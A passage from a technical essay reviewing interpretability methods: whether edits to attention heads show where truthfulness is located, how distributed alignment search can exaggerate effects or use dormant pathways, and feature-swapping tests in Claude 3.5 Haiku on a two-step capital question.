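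In Alpaca, a single-head edit has 4,096 trained numbers in *a* and 128 in *b*, so 97 per cent of them determine when and how strongly the edit acts. An edit to a randomly chosen head could therefore use information about truthfulness from other heads in its layer, perhaps including heads with accurate probes. The other heads may carry plenty of this information. *HalluTracer* (2026), a study of detecting false answers from a model's internal states, reports that probes on different heads in the same layer gave similar predictions, with an average correlation of at least 0.65 in each of three models.

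Wang and Veitch note that they could have used a constant strength, but they wanted to come as close as possible to the best edit. Their choice makes it doubtful that a single random head can produce the effect alone. This doubt doesn't justify inferring a location from a successful edit, because an edit through one of the selected heads could also depend on neighbouring heads.

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) ran the more local test. They trained vectors of constant strength, so the edit at one head couldn't respond to the others, and tried them at random heads and at heads chosen by ITI's probes. Their own method, LoFiT, trains a scaling factor for every head and selects the heads with the largest factors. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, with about 3 per cent of heads edited.

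| Model | No edit | ITI: simple vectors | Trained vectors, random heads | Trained vectors, ITI's heads | Trained vectors, LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Training the vectors made far more difference than choosing the heads. Random heads achieved more than 90 per cent of the improvement that ITI's heads did in Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, but only 63 per cent in Llama 2-7B. The 10.5-point gap in Llama 2-7B is the strongest result against Wang and Veitch's conclusion.

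### The advantage on multiple-choice questions

Wang and Veitch also found that the selected heads did slightly better than random ones on multiple-choice questions, even with optimised edits. A multiple-choice score compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model can rank the true answer above the false one and still write something else if both are unlikely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, and they caution that their results aren't rigorous evidence even of this.

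Yin and colleagues' results give this narrower claim some support. When they trained vectors for TruthfulQA at heads that LoFiT had chosen for a different task, accuracy fell by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it could be lower than with random heads. The heads therefore aren't interchangeable, but LoFiT selects them by how much training changes them, which measures where edits have a large effect. Editing a head could greatly change how the model ranks answers even if that head contributes little to the ranking in the unedited model.

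The choice of heads also seems to matter less once the vectors are trained. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected heads with a more elaborate classifier and compared them with ITI's and LoFiT's. In three Llama models, their heads improved multiple-choice scores by a relative 10 to 26 per cent with ITI's simple vectors, but by only 2 to 4 per cent with trained ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads barely overlapped with ITI's, so two methods of locating truthfulness can give almost completely different locations for it.

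Their results for written answers suggest that the choice of heads affects more than multiple-choice scores. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, moving the trained vectors from LoFiT's heads to the heads they had selected raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 12.7 to 21.4 per cent. But both sets of heads were selected, so this comparison doesn't show how random heads would have done. Wang and Veitch tested random heads on written answers and found that they often matched the selected ones.

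### Existing knowledge or new behaviour

Optimising a model to be truthful may create a new behaviour. Wang and Veitch trained their edits on 6,560 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA and tested them on other questions from the same benchmark. An edit could do well on this test by making the model sceptical of popular beliefs, without involving whatever normally makes its answers true or false. Trained directions can also activate dormant pathways, which would make a site seem more important to the original mechanism than it is.

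Some evidence suggests that trained edits learn something specific to the benchmark. After Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, its multiple-choice accuracy on that benchmark rose from 33.7 to 54.5 per cent. On TriviaQA and MMLU, two other sets of factual questions, it rose by only 0.2 points. This evidence is inconclusive because no edit can make a model report facts it never learned, whereas TruthfulQA includes many questions where the model may have learned the truth but repeat a misconception.

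Optimisation can't produce every behaviour, either. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested vectors trained directly to improve a model's reasoning. On 256 problems, the vectors worsened more answers than they improved in the reported settings. The success with truthfulness therefore probably depends on something the model already had, such as knowledge of the right answers. The edit could use that knowledge but express it through a mechanism that the unedited model doesn't use.

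Wang and Veitch's standard is limited because the best edit at a head shows what the head can be made to do, but little about what it does in the unedited model. When editing random heads works as well as editing selected ones, the edit's success isn't evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, but those heads could still be part of the original mechanism. Wang and Veitch go somewhat too far when they conclude that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", since their experiments show only that this kind of edit can't localise it. To find out whether the model needs the selected heads, researchers would have to disable them and see whether its answers became less truthful. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require evidence that those heads are unique or at least necessary.

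### From a general trait to single facts

Truthfulness is easier to edit for than a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. TruthfulQA covers 38 categories of question, and many different changes could raise the average score, so it isn't surprising that optimisers can find such a change at many heads. An edit to a single fact has to make the model produce a particular word for one subject without changing its answers about similar subjects. Facts may also depend more on MLP layers, which Wang and Veitch didn't edit.

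Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that this difference matters. They fine-tuned 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B, selected by analysing how the model does arithmetic, and did no better than with 800 random ones. They attribute this to the important components changing location during training, especially in attention. MLP components moved less, so they expected selecting components to help more with knowledge. They tested this by trying to make a model forget biological knowledge and a pattern-copying skill that depends mainly on attention. For the knowledge, the selected components scored 73.6 per cent on forgetting and random ones 71.6. For the skill, the scores were 95.5 and 95.2. Selection helped more with knowledge, as they predicted, but only by two points over random choice.

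Other work on unlearning also suggests that the problem extends to knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues questioned whether removing knowledge requires changing particular parameters. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), they found that changing randomly selected regions worked equally well. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers planted information at a known location. A search could identify the location accurately, but knowing it still didn't predict where it was better to intervene. Together with the GPT-J edits that worked at almost every layer, these results make it unlikely that Wang and Veitch's finding is specific to truthfulness.

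Random sites don't always work as well as chosen ones, though. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes Soteria, a method that reduces harmful replies by altering heads chosen for their role in producing them. For widely used languages on one benchmark, altering random heads lowered a Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.42 to 0.32, and altering the chosen heads lowered it much further. Differences between sites can also depend on the test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) compares training confined to different depths of Llama-3.1-8B. For step-by-step reasoning, what the model learned transferred best to new tasks when training changed the middle layers, even when the researchers matched the number of trained parameters. Wang and Veitch didn't test whether their edits transferred beyond TruthfulQA,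 so they could have missed differences between heads.

Their result also comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines how five models select a plus or minus sign in mathematical answers. All five selected the sign in identifiable late layers, along a single direction, but the same intervention at those layers succeeded 4 per cent of the time in one model and 93 per cent in another. The share of single heads that can make a model truthful may vary just as widely between models.

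## Patching one direction of an activation and switching on an unused route

The edits to attention heads left an optimiser free to choose what to write at a site. Activation patching is more constrained because it only copies values that the model produced on another prompt, but researchers often copy just part of a state and let an optimiser choose the part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this choice can make a layer look responsible for an answer that it plays almost no role in producing.

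### Copying along a direction

A network can represent a concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, rather than in a single dedicated neuron. The same neurons also take part in other patterns. To change only that concept, an experimenter copies the activation's value along the direction from one run into another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Let *h* be the state at a site when the model runs on a base prompt, *s* the state at the same site on a source prompt, and *v* a vector of length 1 that points in the chosen direction. Patching along *v* gives

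*h*′ = *h* + ((*s* − *h*) · *v*) *v*

The dot product measures how far apart the two states are along *v*, and the patch moves the base state by that distance.

Patching one direction can succeed where patching single neurons fails. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that outputs yes only when both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of both inputs. On the inputs (0, 1), the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94), and on (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs yes if the two values add up to more than 1.8.

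Changing the first input of (0, 1) to a 1 should change the answer from no to yes. Copying only the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run gives a sum of 1.54, and the answer stays no. Copying the component along *v* = (0.94, 0.34) from the same run gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer becomes yes. The first input is carried by this direction, not by either neuron alone.

### Letting an optimiser find the direction

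Nobody knows the right direction in a language model in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with a variable such as whether the subject is plural. The algorithm predicts what the network should output if that variable took its value from the source prompt and everything else stayed as in the base prompt. DAS patches along a trial direction, compares the network's output with this prediction, and uses gradient descent over many pairs of prompts to adjust the direction but not the network's weights.

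The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found directions in the network that scored 100 per cent, while the best alignment with separate groups of neurons scored 73 per cent.

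Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on networks with random weights, which answer at chance. With small hidden layers, DAS couldn't raise the score. With hidden layers orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, it could, because the search had far more accidental structure to choose from. They took this test as a check that DAS can't create a behaviour from nothing. But success also depends partly on the size of the layer being searched, and MLP layers in language models are large.

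### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues built the smallest network in which the method goes wrong. It takes one number, *x*, and returns the same number. The hidden layer has three neurons with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × (neuron 1) + 2 × (neuron 2) + 1 × (neuron 3)

Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected, since its output weight is zero. Neuron 2 is connected but dormant, because it is zero on every input. The network's output therefore comes from neuron 3 alone.

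Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows the neurons' values in each run and after each of two patches to the base run.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched along neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched along the sum of neurons 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch uses *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), which amounts to 2.83 along *v*, so the patch adds 2 to neuron 1 and 2 to neuron 2. Only the change to neuron 2 affects the output, adding 4 to it.

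Patching either of these neurons alone would do nothing, because neuron 1 has no influence on the output and the patch would only replace neuron 2's zero with another zero. Patching along their sum changes the output because neuron 1 differs between the two runs and neuron 2 affects the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture gives the strongest effect. Neuron 3, the only one that carries the answer in a normal run, still holds the old value. The patch produces exactly the output that a correct explanation would predict, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

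### Name order in GPT-2 Small

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of sentence as Zhang and Nanda, in which Mary and John go somewhere together, John hands something over, and the next word should be *Mary*. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups but contributes very little to the task.

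Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for name order, one in the neurons of that MLP layer and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that gave the two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch should make the model write *John*. They mainly measured how much the patch narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A drop of 100 per cent would make the two scores equal, and a larger drop would put the wrong name ahead.

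| Patch | Drop in the gap (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP layer: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP layer: whole state | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6 | 54.8 |

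Patching the direction in the MLP layer removed 46.7 per cent of the gap. In a typical sentence, that would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Copying the layer's whole state, which includes that direction, slightly raised those odds instead.

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that the next step ignores. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space don't affect the layer's output. Removing the disconnected part from the learned direction removed most of the direction's effect, as it would in the three-neuron network.

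Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, so memorised examples don't explain the result. They also repeated the search with random weights in place of the MLP layer's own, adding the change produced by the patch to the real layer's output, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no information about name order, so the effect depends on the layer's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

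They accept the direction in the residual stream as real. Patching it had much the same effect with or without the part that the name-copying heads ignore, and copying the whole state had a similar effect. The four heads that write the name-order signal were the only components whose contributions along this direction differed between the two name orders. Everything at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal from an earlier component could bypass the patch.

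### A patch as a weight edit

Makelov and colleagues then connected these patches to edits like ROME's. Let *W* be the MLP layer's output matrix. Patching along *v* changes the layer's output by

*Wh*′ − *Wh* = ((*s* − *h*) · *v*) *Wv*

A rank-one edit replaces *W* with *W* + *ab*ᵀ, which changes the output on the same state by (*b* · *h*) *a*. If *a* equals the right-hand side of the equation above and *b* · *h* = 1, this change is identical to the patch's. So for every such patch, some rank-one edit gives exactly the same output at that token, and ROME's formula gives the *b* that disturbs other inputs least.

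In the three-neuron network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1) and *a* is 4. With *b* = (1, 0, 0), the edited weights are (4, 2, 1), so an input of 1 now produces 5. The edit has connected neuron 1, whose output weight was 0, to the output. Unlike the patch, the edit applies to every input, so an input of 5 now produces 25. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues turned patches for 40 pairs of facts into edits, and the model's predictions were almost the same as with the patches.

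The reverse is only approximately true. A ROME edit can make larger changes than any patch along a vector of length 1, so the experiment used the patch *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*, where *v* can have any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this patch closely reproduced ROME's effects. Removing the disconnected part of *v* reduced the rewrite score to below 0.001.

This could explain why edits in GPT-J succeeded at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. An edit needs a layer whose neurons respond differently to different subjects and whose output matrix can produce output that later attention heads use. MLP layers between the subject's representation and those heads will usually meet both conditions, whether or not they store the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But an edit's success doesn't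 show that the layer held the old fact.

But their evidence for facts has gaps. The close match begins at layer 20, just above ROME's usual layer 18, and they judged it by the original prompts and the overall size of the change, not by paraphrases. They also found that copying a whole MLP layer's state from a prompt about another subject hardly affected the answer, which suggests that the layer doesn't supply the fact. But Meng and colleagues' tracing had found negligible effects for single MLP layers and large ones for blocks of ten, so a layer that supplied a tenth of a fact would probably look inactive in this test. The equivalence therefore shows that an edit can succeed without a stored fact, but doesn't rule out that a particular layer stores part of one.

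### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues treat a direction as suspect if it loses its effect without its disconnected part. The main argument in the reply is that neuron 3 in the three-neuron network is also suspect by that test.

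The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so moving the state along (0, −1, 2) leaves it unchanged. Neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly along (0, −1, 2), and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20 per cent of the effect of patching neuron 3, the neuron the network actually uses. Wu and colleagues argue that states normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful explanation will often include some of this variation.

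Makelov and colleagues concede a related point in their appendix. If the same hidden layer is described with rotated axes, the suspicious direction takes over neuron 3's role, and a disconnected and a dormant direction appear elsewhere. Calling neuron 3 the real route in the toy network therefore depends on treating individual neurons as the natural units. For GPT-2, they rely on larger units instead, namely attention heads and MLP layers. These do different jobs, and a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix their activations.

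In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and they got about the same result when they repeated the search (4 per cent in the MLP layer and 70 per cent in the residual stream). They add that the gap measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by about half while the model's behaviour stays the same. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect many directions could do that.

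The argument about neuron 3 shows that the test fails as a definition and that the fall from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent is weak evidence on its own. But it doesn't explain why copying the whole layer had the opposite effect, or why random weights worked even better. The example with probabilities near one half is also far from the actual task, where the model starts out strongly favouring the right name. Several components share the name-order signal, so changing one could matter without reversing many answers. Still, a researcher using DAS in the normal way would probably have discarded a direction with 4.2 per cent accuracy, so the case doesn't show that DAS often misleads careful users.

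The objection about single facts is fair if the aim is to find a general variable for landmarks and cities. It is weaker against the account of editing, because ROME also fits its vector to one fact at a time.

Part of the dispute is about what researchers are trying to explain. Wu and colleagues say they would regard well-supported examples of dormant pathways as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". That may be right for someone who wants to know what a network could compute, but a dormant pathway is by definition not part of the original mechanism.

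### Planting dormant pathways

*Interpretability in the Wild* made the name-order case unusually easy to judge. In most networks, nobody knows which route an intervention should use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's normal states into harmless ones and ones that activate hidden pathways, but leaves open how to tell them apart.

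Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt and become active only when an intervention pushes later layers outside their normal states. Switching the pathways off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model should continue with *he*, Liu and Chen used DAS to change the pronoun. When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in GPT-2 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures reflect how strong the planted pathways were, so they can't be used to estimate how common dormant pathways are. They do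 confirm that DAS can succeed often while using the wrong mechanism. Checking whether the patched state looked unusual didn't help detect this. On the pronoun task, successes that used planted pathways tended to be closer to normal states than other successes were, by two common measures of distance.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in the unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successes with DAS and other standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the cases that used planted pathways of this kind. It caught at most 2.6 per cent when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, so it could have missed subtler pathways. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of its successes on agreement seemed to rely on abnormal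 activity.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen changed the training of DAS to penalise unusual activity in later layers. This cut the share of pronoun successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from almost 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Dormant pathways are an extreme case of something more common. On CausalGym, a benchmark that compares methods for finding directions, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching at the same model sizes, even though the whole state contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

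They take whole-state patching as the reference. It learns nothing and selects nothing, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on through a site. Let Δ = *s* − *h* be the difference between the two states, and let *w* be the gradient of the output, with one number for each coordinate of the state. To first order, which means treating the output as a straight-line function of the state, patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has the effect

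effect of *d* = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

The effects of patching each direction in a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to *w* · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. If the effect of one direction exceeds this total, the effects of the others must add up to a negative number.

Suppose the two states differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is *w* = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect is halfway between Δ and *w*, at 22.5 degrees, so *d* = (0.924, 0.383).

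| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Along *d* | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
| Along the perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The two prompts don't differ in the second coordinate, but patching along *d* moves the state by 0.354 there, and the output responds. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount. A patch along (1, 0), the only direction in which the prompts differ, has an effect of 1. In this example, patching along *d* has a larger effect than that, even though *d* is the less faithful direction.

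If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Copying the whole state then has no effect, while copying only the component along a 45-degree direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues use this construction. Their three-neuron network is a special case in which copying along the suspicious direction has the same effect as copying the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects wouldn't detect it.

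When all pairs of prompts share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average difference between the states:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees, the ratio is 1.21. In the models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees for tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Training could therefore find a direction that has a larger effect when patched than the whole activation does.

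### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's vector at the last token, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the wanted answer becomes more probable, even after its probability exceeds that on the source prompt. With this loss, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of copying the whole state.

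They then trained from the same starting directions with a different loss, which penalises any distance from the whole-state effect, above or below. The learned directions' effects now differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. The network, prompts and site were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the original objective.

The pattern inside the network was similar. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the words *sweet* and *cherished* convey the reviewer's opinion. Copying the whole state at *cherished* in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire prompt, while copying only the learned direction had 86 per cent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the model's later attention weights at their base values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9 per cent. Its extra effect came mostly from changing later tokens' attention weights, which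 copying the whole state hardly changed.

Across six small models, distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. When DAS was trained to match the whole-state effect at each site, its results stayed close to that target.

At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, and holding attention fixed removed about three quarters of their combined size. This dependence on attention may be why Liu and Chen found so few dormant pathways in unmodified models, since their check covers only MLP neurons at the last token and cannot detect a route through attention.

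### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger figure.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that figure. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
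3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. In the film review, the ratio was 8.5 at *cherished* in layer 10. At *sweet* in layer 8 it was 0.97, so the learned direction did no more there than the network does by itself. For CausalGym, the comparison implies that DAS leads because of excess effects, not because it finds better sites. But one route that CausalGym reports, inferred from DAS in a Pythia model, also appeared with whole-state patching, so that conclusion doesn't change.

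In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, patching the learned direction has an effect of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for patching the whole state, so most of the effect appears without learning a direction. In the MLP layer, the figures are 46.7 and −8 per cent. This comparison distinguishes the two cases without the test that Wu and colleagues criticised. One could still argue that the MLP layer contains two real signals that cancel out, but the rest of the network would receive only their sum.

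The reference measures only the size of an effect, so a direction that matches the whole state's effect may still be the wrong one, as in the three-neuron network. The reference also combines at most two places in one layer. If ten MLP layers together supply the Space Needle's city, patching any one of them could have almost no effect, and step 3 would wrongly lead us to doubt a layer that contributes.

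Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches that copy states between prompts, and they caution that their numbers don't apply to weight edits. ROME's optimiser has more freedom than DAS because the vector it writes doesn't have to come from another run. The matching reference for such an edit is still an open question.

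## The capital of the state containing Dallas: changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An account of the steps a model takes to reach an answer can be tested more strictly than a claim about where a fact is located, because changing one step should change the later ones in a predictable way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, which the model completes with *Austin*. The model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

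### A substitute for the MLP layers

Neurons are poorly suited to such an account because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units are called features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.

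Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With *x*ₗ as the residual stream at layer *l*, the feature activations are

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *l* is

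*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁→ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂→ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ→ₗ *a*ₗ

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* to reduce the difference between the estimated and actual MLP outputs. It also penalises active features, so most stay at zero. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its estimates have a normalised error of 21.7 per cent.

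Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In a small 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. That is too rough for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed amounts and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

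### The graph for one prompt

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of all the effects on it. Suppose a Texas feature gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from a feature for the word *state*, and 0.4 from an error term. Its input is 3.0, and two thirds of that comes from the Dallas feature. Nobody can trace the 0.4 further back, because error terms have no inputs.

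An attribution graph contains these effects for a whole prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions. An algorithm removes the features that influence the answer least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then labelled the remaining features and grouped those with similar roles by hand, before measuring the effects of any intervention.

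In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas, helped by features for *state*, activate a group of Texas features. Features for the word *capital* separately activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score for *Austin*, both directly and through a "say Austin" group. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" group, bypassing Texas.

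### Suppressing and swapping features

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They first suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to −2 times its normal activation. A feature with a normal activation of 5 goes to −10, a change three times as large as switching it off.

Haiku normally gives *Austin* a probability of 98 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, the most likely answers were *Albany* (34 per cent) and *Sacramento* (33 per cent), as one would expect if the model still had to name a state capital but lacked the information about which state. Suppressing the Texas group left no answer clearly ahead, with *Austin* at 6 per cent. Suppressing either of the groups related to capitals made *Texas* the most likely next word. Suppressing the *state* group only lowered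 *Austin* to 91 per cent.

They then replaced the intermediate step. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features for California, and put these into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas group. If Haiku goes through the state to reach the capital, it should now answer *Sacramento*. They did the same with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results, all with Texas at −2:

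| Features put in | Strength | New answer | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | +2 | Sacramento | 97 |
| Georgia | +2 | Atlanta | 78 |
| British Columbia | +8 | Victoria | 92 |
| China | +8 | Beijing | 66 |
| Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople | 93 |

The three places that aren't US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the features for those places fit less naturally into a computation set up for a state.

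### Why the right capital is hard to get by accident

A ROME edit searches for a vector that produces the wanted answer, but the swap involved no such search. The transcoder learned to reproduce MLP outputs on general text, and the California features came from a different prompt. To output the right capital, Haiku's later layers had to combine the new place with the request for a capital.

A dormant pathway could produce one such match by luck, but to produce all five it would have to connect each place with its own capital. It would be odd if a model had learned those connections but didn't use them to answer questions about capitals. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed during their interventions, which reduces the risk of the inflated effects that trained directions can produce.

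Despite its 97 per cent, the California result is weaker evidence than the results for Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople. *Sacramento* was already one of Haiku's two main guesses when the model lost the Dallas signal, and the other four capitals were not.

A more serious worry is that the California features, which came from a prompt whose answer was *Sacramento*, might carry some of that answer with them. The swap would then be closer to forcing an output. The suppression results suggest this isn't the full explanation. When the researchers suppressed the *capital* features but left the Texas features alone, Haiku output *Texas* instead of *Austin*, so a representation of the state doesn't produce its capital unless the request for a capital is also represented. A further test would be to put the California features into a question about a state's largest city, where the answer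 should become *Los Angeles* if the features represent the state.

Predictions of this kind can fail, which is partly why their success is informative. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers, though both results fit the broader claim that the last digit has its own path.

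The best control for location comes from a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the *rabbit* features there changed the continuation to "a powerful habit", so it affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to make the line end in *green*. They suppressed the features for the two planned words and added a *green* feature, intervening at one token at a time, and this had an effect only at the line break. ROME edits in GPT-J, by contrast, succeeded at nearly every layer.

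### How much freedom the experimenters had

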